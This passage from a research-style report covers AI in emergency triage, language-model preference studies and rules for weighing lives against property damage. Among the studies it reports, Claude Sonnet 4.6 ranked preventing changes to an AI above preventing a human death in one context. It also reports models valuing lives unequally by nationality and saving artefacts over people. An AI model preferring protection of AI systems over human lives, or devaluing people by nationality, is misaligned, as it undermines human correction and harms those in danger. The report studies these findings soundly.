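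Scattered errors also do less harm than errors in one direction. An agency comparing whole districts can tolerate many wrong labels if about as many are too high as too low. It cannot count on that balance when satellite images understate damage, or when large apartment buildings are rare in the training data, as they are in CLARKE's, because those errors would all put the same kind of district at a disadvantage.

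### Ranking emergency calls

Dispatch centres have used software to rank calls for decades. In the Medical Priority Dispatch System, one of the most widely used, the call-taker asks scripted questions and the answers determine a code. The local service decides which type of response each code gets. Like START, such a system can leave money out entirely. Machine learning changes the method by finding patterns in what callers say. EU law classes software that prioritises emergency calls as high-risk.

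*Machine learning as a supportive tool to recognize cardiac arrest in emergency calls* (Blomberg et al., 2019) tested a model on recordings of 108,607 calls to Copenhagen's emergency service, including 918 cardiac arrests. The model recognised 84.1% of the arrests, while the dispatchers had recognised 72.5%. By the study's figures, the model also raised about 15 additional false alarms for each additional arrest it found. That ratio would be acceptable in a city with idle ambulances, but in a disaster each false alarm might take an ambulance from someone else.

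The gain mostly disappeared when dispatchers used the model on live calls. In a randomised trial, *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (2021), Blomberg and colleagues sent the model's alerts to dispatchers in half of the suspected cases. Dispatchers recognised 93.1% of confirmed cardiac arrests with alerts and 90.5% without them, a difference that could be due to chance. Dispatchers may have discounted the alerts, or may already have suspected most of the arrests that the model detected.

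Few systems have been tested this way. Peralta, Msheik and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Disaster Medicine*, reviewed 168 studies of AI in disasters and health emergencies. Researchers tested the system on outside data in 13 of those studies and tracked it in real use in only two.

### Language models in triage tests

Most experiments with language models use written cases. *DispatchMAS* (2025) summarises early studies in which models' triage decisions agreed moderately to strongly with those of paramedics. More recent results range from excellent to poor, largely because the tests differ.

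*ALLMTS* (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2 model on 50 written scenarios. With the paper's own method, which used written triage rules, the model chose the right level of urgency in 49 of them (98%). Two older methods, which relied on what the same model already knew, got 70% and 58% right. They rated 10% and 18% of cases as less urgent than they were, the kind of error most likely to kill. An agency could therefore gain more from giving a model clear rules than from buying a better model, though 50 scenarios are too few to show how often rare errors happen.

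*Agentic AI for Clinical Urgency Mapping and Queue Optimization* (2026) simulated a busy outpatient clinic and reported less impressive results. A language model ranked 368 patients and matched the expected urgency level for only 47% of them. Much of the disagreement came from 120 patients whom the designers had deliberately given mild symptoms but a worrying medical history. The model rated nearly all of these as more urgent than their symptoms suggested. Among the other 248, it matched the expected level for 69% and rated about a quarter too low. It identified 12 of the 13 critical patients, but with so few of them, the true rate could be as low as 64%.

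The whole run cost $1.58, so an agency can afford to have a model rank every call. That makes it more important to know which calls the model ranks too low.

Tests on written cases also miss a problem that arises in conversation. In *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (2026), researchers asked models for a triage level at five points in a conversation between a nurse and a patient. The models did no better with the whole conversation than with only the patient's first complaint. A caller who first reports a flooded kitchen and later mentions that their grandmother can't breathe could therefore stay too low in the queue.

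*Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (2026) tested a model as a less expensive alternative to clinicians for grading two AI triage tools for patients. The model's ratings agreed only weakly with the clinicians' and were stricter. Agreement improved for one tool when researchers gave the model reference answers that clinicians had written.

Even the correct answers in these tests can be proxy labels. In *LLM-Assisted Emergency Triage Benchmark* (Sebastian, Tobden and Solaiman, 2025), models predict which patients will die in hospital or move to intensive care. Moves to intensive care depend partly on how many beds the hospital had, so a model trained on them may learn to rate patients at crowded hospitals as less urgent. *From Promising Capability to Pervasive Bias* (2025) used Korean hospital records in which three experts had revised the triage levels in hindsight, which should measure need better.

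The same study inserted demographic details into patient records to see whether the models' answers changed. A disaster agency could run a similar test for house prices by changing only the address in a call to one on an expensive street. If the call moves up the queue, economic value is affecting the ranking.

Only a few tests concern mass casualties. Kirch, Hebenstreit and Samwald (2024), in *TRIAGE*, tested models on questions that medical professionals had written for disaster training. Most models did better than chance, and they did best when the prompt was neutral or factual. Adding ethical reminders did not improve scores, although it had on other ethics tests. Prompts designed to mislead the models lowered their scores, but the scores stayed above chance.

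*A Comparative Analysis on Ethical Benchmarking in Large Language Models* (2024) includes an answer that shows why a model's reasoning deserves attention as well as its score. A child trapped under rubble had no pulse and was not breathing, and the model classed her as dead or dying, as START probably would. But part of its reasoning was that freeing her would take "significant resources" that others could use better. START does not consider the resources a rescue would take. The same reasoning could lead to a fatal error if a trapped child were still breathing.

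Comparisons between AI and people also need care. According to The Watchers' *Structured AI beats humans in disaster decision-making by 39%*, an AI system made correct decisions 88% of the time in a set of disaster scenarios, while people did so 61% to 66% of the time. *Structured AI Decision-Making in Disaster Management* (2025), the original study, had 61 human participants, of whom only 12 worked in rescue or relief. Those 12 did about as well as the participants who were disaster victims or volunteers. If experience made no difference to the score, the test may have measured agreement with its designers more than skill at rescue.

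### Lives against property in hypothetical choices

When asked directly, language models usually put life above property. *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* (2025) used the Heinz dilemma, in which a man can save his dying wife only by stealing a drug. In their reasoning, the models stressed that life comes before property. But in *A Comparative Analysis of Ethical and Safety Gaps in LLMs* (2025), the Chinese model DeepSeek sometimes saved a vault of priceless artefacts instead of people, on the grounds that the artefacts had more long-term value.

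People also sometimes choose money over lives. *Pull or Not to Pull?* (2025) compares models with the results of an online poll that drew about 14 million votes on one question. When asked whether they would give up their life savings to stop a trolley from killing five people, 43% of voters said no. For a voter with $50,000, that answer implies a value of at most $10,000 per life. Many of the voters were probably joking, but a model trained on such answers would not distinguish the jokes from sincere answers.

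Models can also give too much priority to living beings over property. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) tested models on hypothetical decisions by robots. In simple control cases, models usually protected whichever side faced the greater physical harm. But when the choice was between a living being and property, they could favour the living being even if it was hardly in danger. In one conversation, a model rated a dog's risk of injury as low and a camera's risk of damage as high, yet its reasoning still put living beings before property.

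That resembles giving lives strict priority over money. Protecting a safe dog means losing one camera, but a dispatch system with the same priority might send its only team to a call with almost no danger while a water treatment plant floods. Losing the plant could then endanger far more people than the call did.

Smaller trade-offs show how much the choice of model matters. *Cash or Comfort?* (2025) offered six models between €0.10 and €1,000 to put up with various discomforts, and looked for the sum at which each accepted half the time. For a moderately painful stimulus, four models reached that point at €1 to €5. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, reached it at almost €150, and Mixtral refused every offer. An agency that replaced one model with another could therefore change its trade-offs roughly thirtyfold or more without changing its instructions.

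### Exchange rates from forced choices

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tried to measure such trade-offs systematically. They showed a model two outcomes, asked which state of the world it would prefer, and allowed it to answer only "A" or "B". In one pair, the model had to choose between saving a child from terminal illness and saving OpenAI's model weights from deletion (weights are the numbers that make up a trained model). The main experiments covered 500 outcomes and 23 models. They asked each question in both orders because models may favour whichever option comes first.

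They then gave each outcome a score, or utility, that best explained the choices. If outcome *x* has an average score *μ*ₓ and a spread *σ*ₓ, the chance that the model prefers *x* to *y* is

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((*μ*ₓ − *μ*ᵧ) ÷ √(*σ*ₓ² + *σ*ᵧ²))

where Φ turns the gap between the scores into a probability, with a gap of zero giving 50%. To compare numbers of lives, they fitted a curve for each country:

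*U*(*N*) = *a* × ln(*N*) + *b*

Here *N* is the number of lives, and *a* and *b* describe how the model's score rises for that country. An exchange rate is the number of lives in one country that gets the same score as one life in another. For GPT-4o, about ten American lives got the same score as one Japanese life. Asking the model directly whether it has such a preference may produce a denial.

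The formula makes these rates highly sensitive to differences in *b*. If two countries have the same *a*, their exchange rate is *e*^(*d*/*a*), where *d* is the difference between their *b* values. Halving *d* would cut a rate of ten to about three. Because the score is logarithmic, going from 10 lives to 100 adds only as much to it as going from 1 to 10. Slovic found the same numbness to large numbers in people. A rescue service that used such a curve would undervalue the apartment blocks in the earlier example.

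Mazeika and colleagues tested whether the scores depended on wording. They translated the questions into seven languages, added typos, rephrased the question, renamed the options and inserted long records of software work. The scores stayed highly correlated. But they covered hundreds of outcomes, from receiving $10 to an asteroid strike, so the exchange rate between two similar outcomes could still have changed a lot.

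Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) found this in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*. They tested five models, ranging from a small version of Meta's Llama to Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 50 outcomes. They asked every question in five contexts: on its own, and while the model was writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The models could reason before choosing, unlike in the main experiment by Mazeika and colleagues. Each model made 122,500 choices.

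The rankings stayed broadly the same across contexts, with an average correlation of 0.96, but 61% of the outcomes moved significantly in rank between at least two contexts. For the typical pair of outcomes, the highest exchange rate was 2.47 times the lowest. For money and a human life, it was 1.89 times the lowest. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was writing a school essay, it ranked preventing changes to an AI above preventing one death for six of the seven world regions where the death could occur, but it did so for none of them when it answered the bare question.

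The factor of 1.89 may understate how much the dollar value of a life changes, because Trhlik and colleagues divided the score for preventing a death by the score for a sum such as $1 million, and scores do not rise in proportion to money. Suppose $1 million scores 2 and $100 million scores 3. If the score for preventing a death rises from 2 to 3, the ratio increases by only half, but the sum with the same score as preventing a death rises from $1 million to $100 million.

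*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports that when models must answer with a single token, such as one letter, their choices are affected by the position of the options and by which other options are offered. Asking in both orders can cancel out the effect of position, but not the effect of the other options. Trhlik and colleagues repeated their experiments with single-letter answers and found the same general pattern, so the shifts between contexts do not come only from letting the model reason.

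A model's stated preferences may not guide what it does, either. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) first used forced choices to rank models' preferences among outcomes, such as saving 1,000 people in a named country from terminal illness. It then told models that success at a task would bring about one of those outcomes. The study reports a gap between the models' preferences and their behaviour. This is somewhat reassuring about the ten-to-one rate between American and Japanese lives, but it also means that a model that answers a forced-choice test perfectly could still rank real calls badly.

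The most reliable result for an emergency service is the broad finding that models generally rank saving a life above receiving money. The experiments cannot supply a dollars-per-life figure for a dispatch system. All four contexts that Trhlik and colleagues added were writing tasks, and the team did not test medical or legal prompts. A dispatcher's instructions, with a queue of calls and one free ambulance, could shift the dollars-per-life rate again.

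## Ways to specify the priority between lives and property

The people responsible for a dispatch system have to write its rule for weighing lives against property themselves. They could assign a monetary value to a life, always put lives before property, or set a limit on the risk to life and reduce economic losses within it. They could also show deaths and economic losses separately for a person to judge, or publish the available trade-offs before anyone chooses.

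Suppose that one rescue team can reach only one of three sites.

| Site | Expected deaths prevented | Damage prevented |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | $5 million |
| B | 0.1 | $60 million |
| C | 0.5 | $25 million |

The five rules treat these sites very differently.

| Rule | Setting | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One stated price | $11.8 million per life | B, C, A |
| One stated price | $13.7 million per life | B, A, C |
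| One stated price | $50 million per life | A, B, C |
| One stated price | $100 million per life | A, C, B |
| Strict priority for lives | None | A, C, B |
| Limit on expected deaths | At most 1 | Team goes to A |
| Limit on expected deaths | At most 2.2 | Team goes to C |
| Limit on expected deaths | At most 2.5 | Team goes to B |
| Separate scales, higher colour only | PAGER's thresholds | Three-way tie |
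| Published options | None | All three stay on the list |

### One stated price

With a value per life of *v*, each site's score is

score = *v* × expected deaths prevented + damage prevented

and the team goes to the highest score. At $13.7 million per life, A scores $32.4 million, B $61.4 million and C $31.9 million. As the price rises, A overtakes C at $13.3 million and B at about $29 million, and C overtakes B at $87.5 million.

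A single price is attractive mainly because it makes decisions consistent. If the estimates are right, nobody can rearrange the team's decisions to save more property without losing more lives. California's power companies have had to use this rule since a 2022 change described in the California Public Utilities Commission's *Order Instituting Rulemaking to Refine the Risk-Based Decision-Making Framework* (2026).

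A single price works badly when the ranking changes within the range of reasonable prices. If a second team arrives, it goes to C at $11.8 million, the figure California first required, but to A at $13.7 million. The ranking depends just as much on the damage estimates. If the team would prevent only $30 million of damage at B, instead of the estimated $60 million, the order at $13.7 million becomes A, C, B, as under strict priority. Loss estimates made soon after a disaster are often wrong by more than a factor of two, so anyone who objects to sending the team to B has reason to question the $60 million as well as the price.

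### Strict priority for lives

Under strict priority, a site with more expected deaths to prevent always ranks higher, and damage counts only when the deaths are exactly equal.

Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) recommended a rule of this kind for self-driving cars. The transport minister appointed the commission, whose members included lawyers, philosophers, car makers and a bishop. In rule 7, it asks designers to program vehicles to accept damage to property or animals if this prevents injury to people. The rules are not binding (law firm Bird & Bird, *Guidance notes on automated driving published*), but the government adopted a plan to implement them two months later (Bird & Bird, *German Government to adopt ethical rules for automated driving*).

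The commission knew the rule could go wrong. A car that damages a road tanker to avoid a pedestrian might cause an oil spill, and some property damage could black out a city. To minimise injuries in such cases, a car would have to predict how many people the property damage would hurt. Cars could not do that in 2017, so the commission preferred a simple rule that was feasible and would do the most good in most accidents. The argument is a good one in the case of cars, because they have a fraction of a second to react and the only property they endanger is usually a fence or another car.

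A dispatch system has more time and far more property at stake. Suppose sending the team to a fourth site would prevent 0.101 expected deaths and save no property. Strict priority ranks this site above B, giving up $60 million in property to prevent 0.001 more expected deaths, or $60 billion per life. Nobody can estimate deaths that precisely, so an error in the estimate could easily decide where the team goes. Exact ties almost never happen when software calculates to many decimal places, so in practice strict priority gives property no weight.

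It also sets no limit on safety spending. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Overall Residual Risk, Risk Tolerance and Simple Optimization* (2024), a staff proposal, quotes an earlier decision in which the regulator imagined a company with unlimited resources. Such a company could keep adding safety measures until its risk reached zero, which the regulator called absurd.

The German commission was less sure about how to compare numbers of lives. It ruled out sacrificing one person to save several others. When several people are already in danger, it thought that choosing the action that loses the fewest lives was reasonable, but its members did not fully agree and asked for more research. Everyone at the three sites is already in danger, so a designer who cites the commission for putting A above C relies on a point the commission left open.

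### Ignoring small differences in deaths

Designers can fix strict priority by setting a minimum difference in expected deaths. Suppose the system ranks two sites by expected deaths only when those differ by at least 0.5, and by damage otherwise. The site with 0.101 expected deaths then ranks below B, as most people would want, and the original three sites rank in the order A, B, C.

But the repaired rule can contradict itself. Suppose A is already safe and the team must choose between B, C and a new site, D, where it would prevent 0.8 expected deaths and $10 million of damage.

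- B beats C, because the deaths differ by only 0.4 and B has more property.
- C beats D, because the deaths differ by only 0.3 and C has more property.
- D beats B, because the deaths differ by 0.7.

No site ranks first. If the software compares B with C and then the winner with D, the team goes to D. If it starts with C and D, the team goes to B, and if it starts with B and D, the team goes to C. The order in which calls arrive could therefore decide who gets help.

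Sorting sites into fixed bands, such as 0 to 0.5 expected deaths and 0.5 to 1, makes the ranking consistent again. But the original problem returns at the edge of each band, where a site with 0.51 expected deaths outranks one with 0.49, however much property the second has. To avoid both problems, a system has to trade deaths against property at some finite rate, although the rate can vary with the size of the disaster.

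### A limit on the risk to life

Another approach is to set the largest number of expected deaths that the agency will tolerate, *L*, and then save as much money as possible:

prevent the most damage, provided that the remaining expected deaths ≤ *L*

Without a team, the three sites have 2.6 expected deaths in total. Sending the team to A leaves 0.6, sending it to C leaves 2.1 and sending it to B leaves 2.5. A limit of 1 expected death therefore allows only A. A limit of 2.2 allows either A or C, and the team goes to C because C has more property.

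No single price per life would ever put C first, because a mix of A and B does better on both counts. In two such emergencies, going to C both times would prevent one expected death and $50 million of damage, while going to A once and B once would prevent 2.1 expected deaths and $65 million of damage. An agency that applies a limit to each emergency separately can therefore save fewer lives and less property than it could have.

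Limits suit dams better, because the same people live below a dam for years. The Bureau of Reclamation's *Public Protection Guidelines* (2022) covers 360 dams and dikes in the western United States. The bureau's threshold for the yearly probability of failure depends on how many people a failure would kill.

| Deaths if the dam fails | Threshold per year | Expected deaths per year at the threshold |
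|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.0001 |
| 10 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.001 |
| 100 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.001 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1 million | 0.001 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 1 million | 0.01 |

The best argument for a limit is that it protects people who have few neighbours. Suppose a dam has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing each year and would kill one farmer. At $13.7 million per life, preventing the failure is worth only $13,700 a year, which would not pay for much work on the dam. But the farmer's risk is ten times the bureau's threshold of 1 in 10,000 a year, which is the same for a lone farmhouse as for a village of ten people. The bureau justifies this threshold by comparing it with the average American's chance of dying in a given year from any cause, which is about 90 times higher.

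The threshold stops falling at 1 in a million because the bureau doubts that spending more on such a safe dam makes economic sense, and because such dams would compete for money with more dangerous ones. As a result, the bureau tolerates ten times as many expected deaths from a dam that could kill 10,000 people as from one that could kill 1,000. To compensate, it expects its engineers to look harder for practicable improvements at the dams that could kill the most people.

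The bureau forbids engineers to remove standard safety features just to save money, even if the estimated risk would stay below the threshold. It also asks them to consider improvements to dams that already meet the threshold, unless the cost is grossly out of proportion to the benefit. Its example of a disproportionate project is rebuilding an entire spillway to cut the yearly chance of failure from 2 in 10 million to 1 in 10 million. Even if a failure would kill 1,000 people, that would prevent only 0.0001 expected deaths a year, worth $1,370 at $13.7 million per life.

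A limit still requires a price on life, because judging what is disproportionate takes at least a rough idea of what a life is worth. The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Interim Approach for Risk-Informed Designs for Dam and Levee Projects* (2022) tells engineers to "hold life safety paramount" and bring risks down to tolerable levels, but it allows an exception where the costs exceed the benefits. To apply that exception, an engineer also has to decide how much saving a life is worth.

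The California Public Utilities Commission has considered a stricter version with three tiers. A company would have to reduce risks above an upper limit whatever the cost, and reduce those in the middle if the benefits justified it, but could leave those below a lower limit alone. The commission's staff called this a worthy aspiration but worried about how reducing risks "regardless of cost" would affect electricity bills. The rule doesn't cap what a company must spend per life saved on risks just above the upper limit, while it requires no spending on those below the lower limit, even if the benefits would far exceed the cost.

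A limit on deaths can also miss disasters that kill nobody. In February 2017 the spillway at Oroville Dam in California was so badly damaged that more than 180,000 people had to leave their homes, and reconstruction cost over $1 billion. The dam did not breach, so a system designed to detect only breaches and the resulting deaths would have missed the danger. The incident led the Bureau of Reclamation to start assessing events that cause serious harm without a breach.

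### Separate scales and human judgment

The bureau plots deaths on one chart and puts the economic losses from non-breach incidents in a separate grid, with four levels of likelihood and four of cost. Each option gets two ratings, one for deaths and one for money, and a person compares the pairs without a fixed rate for converting deaths into money.

A written argument suits decisions that are rare, slow and hard to reduce to numbers. For each dam, the bureau's engineers write one that checks the estimated risk against the dam's design, condition and past performance. They can recommend leaving a dam alone even if its estimated risk is above the threshold, or repairing one whose risk is below it. Because the estimates are rough, a written argument is a better basis for spending millions of dollars than an estimate slightly above the threshold.

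The weakness is that nobody has to state how much money would outweigh a death, and two officials could treat identical dams differently. The bureau also tells its engineers to argue for one decision instead of presenting a balanced summary, so the officials who approve the decision may not see the strongest argument for the alternative.

Separate scales for deaths and losses can fail to rank sites if a dispatcher sees only the higher of the two colours. On PAGER's earthquake scale, A is yellow for both deaths and losses, while B and C are green for deaths and yellow for losses. The dispatcher would therefore see yellow for all three, although the team could prevent 20 times as many deaths at A as at B. Showing both colours would distinguish A from the others, but B and C would still look the same.

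### A published set of options

An agency can also work out what each option would achieve, publish the results and let accountable officials choose. It should first remove any option if another does at least as well on every measure and clearly better on at least one. Economists call the remaining options Pareto optimal.

This can settle part of an argument without assigning any price. *Risk-Based Evaluation of Flood Warning and Preparedness Systems* (Haimes, Li and colleagues, 1995), a study for the Army Corps, compared four plans for Moorefield, West Virginia.

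| Plan | Cost per year | Expected flood damage per year | Average damage in the worst 1% of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | $0 | $377,000 | $6.7 million |
| Warning system | $50,000 | $159,000 | $4.1 million |
| Levees and floodwalls | $865,000 | $204,000 | $5.7 million |
| Both | $915,000 | $84,000 | $3.3 million |

Levees without warnings cost 17 times as much as warnings alone and leave more damage, so warnings alone are the better choice if the estimates are right. Whether to add levees to the warnings is harder to decide. Adding them costs $865,000 a year and prevents another $75,000 of damage, so they would need to provide about $790,000 a year in other benefits, such as lives saved. The warning system's cost was assumed, and its benefits depend on how many residents respond.

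Publishing the options doesn't show which of the three rescue sites to choose, because no site is better than another on both deaths and damage. It may even do harm if officials see C as a fair compromise and keep choosing it, since alternating between A and B would save more lives and more property. A dispatcher also has no time for a public debate. The method works better for choosing a threshold or a budget months in advance.

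California now uses a version of this approach. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Phase 4 Decision* (2025) requires power companies to show the best set of safety projects they could fund with 85%, 90%, 95% and 100% of their forecast costs. The Utility Reform Network (TURN) supported the requirement. Comparing the four sets should show how much safety customers would lose if the regulator cut a company's request by 15%.

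However, the four budgets all depend on the company's own forecast, so a company that asks for twice what it needs will never have to show what half the money would buy. They also don't show how much safety customers could gain by accepting more power cuts. The regulator's staff had proposed charts of that trade-off, comparing several sets of projects that cost about the same but offer different mixtures of safety and reliability.

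Someone still has to choose among the options. In the same decision, the California Public Utilities Commission acknowledged that companies' proposals set an acceptable level of risk only implicitly, and that this level does not reflect what customers want. It put off setting a standard, then reopened the question in April 2026. By then, wildfire work was costing a typical household $250 to $490 a year, according to the commission.

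### What a single price leaves out

Losing property can lead to deaths later. Few people will die if the $60 million at B is insured televisions, but some may if it is a poor town's fishing boats or only water treatment plant. Suppose that every $29 million of damage leads to one later death. Sending the team to either A or B would then prevent about 2.2 deaths, including the later ones. If each dollar of damage led to more deaths than that, even a designer who cared only about deaths would send the team to B.

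Spending on safety can also harm people's health. The Mussey Grade Road Alliance told the regulator that higher electricity bills might be starting to damage the health of the poorest customers. Nobody has a reliable general figure for how many deaths financial losses cause. It makes more sense to estimate the deaths that would follow from losing each hospital, water plant or other place that people's safety depends on than to raise the value of all property.

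With a single price per life, it also makes no difference whether people die together. The two expected deaths at A could be two people who will certainly die without help, or a 1% chance that a building collapses and kills all 200 people inside. The Bureau of Reclamation's thresholds also treat these the same for failures that would kill between 10 and 1,000 people, since a failure that would kill ten times as many people must be ten times less likely. The Dutch criterion for hazardous plants gives more weight to deaths that happen together, since an accident that would kill ten times as many people must be a hundred times less likely.

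Designers who worry about disasters can report the worst outcomes separately instead of changing the price. At Moorefield, the warning system cut expected damage by 58% but cut damage in the worst 1% of cases by only 39%. A council that saw both figures might decide to pay for levees as well, and residents could see the reason for that decision.

Using a single price per life also favours districts with more expensive homes, as FEMA's index does. The $60 million at B could be 100 homes worth $600,000 each. At $13.7 million per life, B would drop from first place to last if the same homes were worth $150,000 each.

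One remedy is to value every home at the same standard amount, such as $300,000. B then scores $31.4 million in either district, and one death counts as much as about 46 homes everywhere. The system would ignore some real losses in the richer district, but that seems acceptable for deciding who gets help first, because it treats families alike.

### What a written specification must contain

Whichever rule an agency picks, people can check it only if the agency writes it down in enough detail to reproduce a ranking. For the three sites, a county might write:

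| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Harms counted | Deaths and damage that the team can still prevent, including later deaths if a hospital or water plant fails. Homes count at $300,000 each. Injuries are left out. |
| Rate or rule | $40 million per expected death |
| Source | Council vote. The rate is about three times the federal figure because the people are already in danger. |
| Range tested | $13.7 million to $100 million. B ranks first below $29 million and A above it. C overtakes B at $87.5 million. |
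| Owner | The county's emergency manager |
| Review date | Every January, and after any disaster that kills someone |

The list of harms should also state which ones the agency left out. Before Oroville, a reader of a dam's risk estimate might not have realised that it ignored evacuations that happen without a breach. Leaving out injuries in the example is questionable, but residents can at least see the omission and object.

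The rate needs units and a price year, and a limit needs a period and a population. "At most one expected death" could mean one per flood or one per year, in one street or in the whole county. If the agency relies on human judgment instead of a formula, it should name who decides and require written reasons.

Citing a number's source lets people judge whether the number fits the purpose. For example, the Bureau of Reclamation publishes the death and population figures behind its comparison with everyday risk, so a critic can check the calculation and argue that a dam should be even safer.

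Tests should vary the estimates as well as the price per life. In the example, the county should also report that, at $40 million per life, A stays ahead of B unless the team could prevent more than $81 million in damage at B. A dispatcher would then know which estimate to check first.

The owner must have the authority to change the rule and a duty to answer questions about it. A vendor can maintain the software but shouldn't own the rate. The German commission also wanted an independent expert body to review the guidance for programming vehicles, and the guidance to be made public. An outside reviewer would be useful for dispatch systems too, because an owner has little reason to look for mistakes in a rule it approved.

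Finally, something should happen when the review date passes. The Army Corps's 2022 guidance carried an expiry date two years after its issue. A county could go further and program its system to warn dispatchers once the date has passed, so that they do not keep using an old price because nobody remembered to change it.

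## How to recover the implied value per life from a running system

Many agencies have no written specification, and a county that has one can still run software that departs from it. An auditor can instead work out the implied value per life from the system itself. The method depends on whether the auditor can read the code, submit test cases to a working copy, or only see a log of past decisions.

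### With the code

An auditor who has the code can calculate the implied value per life from the weights on deaths and damage. The auditor divides each weight by the range of its scale, then divides the result for deaths by the result for damage, as in Henrion's formula for California's power companies. If the score is nonlinear, the auditor repeats the calculation for small and large disasters. If the system compares a probability with an alert threshold, the auditor solves the cost-loss rule for the value per life.

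Some of the settings that matter come before the weights in the calculation. *Quantifying Metrics for Wildfire Ignition Risk from Geographic Data in Power Shutoff Decision-Making* (Piansky, Molzahn and colleagues, 2024) compares six ways of turning a map of fire danger into one number for each power line. Its example uses three imaginary lines that cross three, five and seven squares of the map.

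| | Highest square | Average of squares | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line 1 | 100 | 50 | 150 |
| Line 2 | 100 | 67 | 330 |
| Line 3 | 100 | 60 | 420 |

A company that switched off only the riskiest line would choose line 2 if it ranked lines by average risk and line 3 if it ranked them by the sum. Ranking them by their highest-risk square would produce a tie. An auditor who read only the final threshold would not see which measure the company used.

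The auditor should also rerun some old cases and compare the results with what the live system produced, since the agency may have handed over a different version of the code. Sometimes, as with Google's flash flood model, the code contains no figure for deaths, and the auditor has to examine the procedure used by whoever acts on the forecast.

### With test cases only

If a vendor keeps its code secret but lets an auditor submit cases, the auditor can enter two sites that need the same team, one where the only preventable loss is one expected death, and another where it is $64 million of damage. If the system sends the team to the second site, its implied value per life is at most $64 million, and the auditor tries $32 million next. If the auditor starts with a range of $0 to $128 million, seven such comparisons narrow it to a range $1 million wide.

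An auditor should test disasters of several sizes, because the implied value per life can change with size. If the system is indifferent between one death and $20 million but also between ten deaths and $80 million, the implied value in the second case averages only $8 million per life. If the system gives different answers to the same question, the auditor needs to repeat the question, with the two sites in both orders, to find the sum at which the system picks each site half the time. Researchers use the same approach in forced-choice tests of language models, but an auditor should use the dispatch system's real instructions.

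Many systems have no input for expected deaths, so a test can only measure how they trade occupants against dollars. To get a value per life, the auditor has to estimate the share of occupants who would die without help. Suppose a system gives equal priority to a house with ten people inside and a warehouse where help would prevent $8 million of damage. If one in ten people in such houses would die without help, the implied value per life is $8 million. If the true risk is one in 20, it is $16 million.

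Dispatchers can answer test cases too, but Laidlaw and Russell (2021) warn in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* that people may judge an abstract comparison differently from one they meet in practice. For human decisions, a log of past choices can therefore be a better source than test cases.

### With decision logs only

A log shows which site got the team and which did not. The auditor fits a choice model, a formula that predicts each decision from the harms at stake. Economists have long studied public agencies this way. McFadden (1976), in *The Revealed Preferences of a Government Bureaucracy*, inferred the rule behind California's choice of freeway routes. For two sites, A and B, a simple version is

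log-odds of choosing A = *β*₁ × (extra expected deaths prevented at A) + *β*₂ × (extra damage prevented at A, in $ millions)

Suppose the best fit to a county's log is *β*₁ = 0.8 and *β*₂ = 0.04. If A would prevent one more death and the damage is equal, the odds of choosing A are about 2.2 to 1. If B would also prevent $20 million more damage, the two terms cancel and the odds are even. The implied value per life is therefore

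*v* = 0.8 ÷ 0.04 = $20 million

Both coefficients are estimates, so the ratio needs an interval. Suppose their standard errors are 0.1 and 0.01, and the errors are independent. The delta method, the usual shortcut, gives a 95% interval of $9 million to $31 million. It assumes that errors in the ratio are symmetrical, which is a poor assumption when the denominator is uncertain. Fieller's method avoids this assumption by including every value *v* for which 0.8 − 0.04*v* is within 1.96 standard errors of zero, where the standard error is √(0.1² + 0.01²*v*²). That gives $12 million to $40 million, so the county might be using the federal figure of $13.7 million or nearly three times as much.

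If the standard error on damage were 0.02 instead of 0.01, the interval would run from $9.5 million to about $1 billion. With slightly worse data, the interval would have no upper bound, and the auditor could not rule out that the system gives lives strict priority over economic losses.

A third approach, the bootstrap, refits the model to many resampled versions of the log and takes the middle 95% of the ratios. The auditor should resample whole disasters rather than single calls, because calls from the same flood share forecast errors and a shortage of boats.

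### What EPA paid to prevent a cancer case

Van Houtven and Cropper (1996), in *When is a Life Too Costly to Save?*, applied this method to EPA's decisions on asbestos. In the 1980s the agency proposed to ban asbestos in 39 products, from brake linings to roofing felt. It estimated the cost of a ban and the number of cancer cases avoided for 31 of them, and banned 21 of those. The ratio of the coefficient on cases avoided to the coefficient on cost implied a value of $49 million per cancer case avoided, in 1989 prices.

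By EPA's figures, the 21 bans would cost about $530 million in total and prevent about 200 cases, or $2.6 million per case. That average is low because a few cheap bans would prevent most of the cases. The ratio of coefficients instead estimates the cost per case at which EPA stopped banning products.

Van Houtven and Cropper give a symmetrical 95% interval of $37 million to $61 million per life, but a symmetrical interval is unreliable here because their coefficient on cost is only about twice its standard error. Fieller's method, applied to their published figures, gives roughly $33 million to $180 million. This wider interval still supports the conclusion that EPA's decisions implied a far higher value per life than workers' wages did (about $5 million at the time), but the estimate is much less precise than the published interval suggests.

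### Which decisions carry information

Nobody learns a county's values from its decision to evacuate on a 95% forecast, since almost any county would do the same. Laidlaw and Russell prove a general version of this for yes-or-no decisions. If the right answer is always obvious, no number of decisions reveals how the decision maker weighs false alarms against misses. What helps is uncertain cases near the threshold. The number of decisions needed is proportional to

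1 ÷ (density of cases near the threshold × precision wanted)

If a tenth as many forecasts fall near the threshold, an auditor needs ten times as many decisions.

Low thresholds also need to be measured more precisely. In the earlier flood example, where an evacuation costs $50 million, a threshold between 9% and 11% implies a value per life of $22 million to $27 million, while a threshold between 1.5% and 3.5% implies $71 million to $166 million.

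### What a Mexican cash programme valued

A system may help one group first because it values that group more, or because that group benefits more from help. *What Do Policies Value?* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) separates the two explanations for PROGRESA, a programme that began paying cash to poor Mexican families in 1997. Officials ranked households by a poverty score based on characteristics such as income, housing and language.

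They first estimated how much each kind of household gained. This was possible because the programme had chosen at random which of 506 villages would join first. They then searched for the weights that best reproduced the ranking of 7,767 households, assuming that

value of helping a household = weight on the household × (weighted gains in consumption, health and schooling + a fixed value for any payment)

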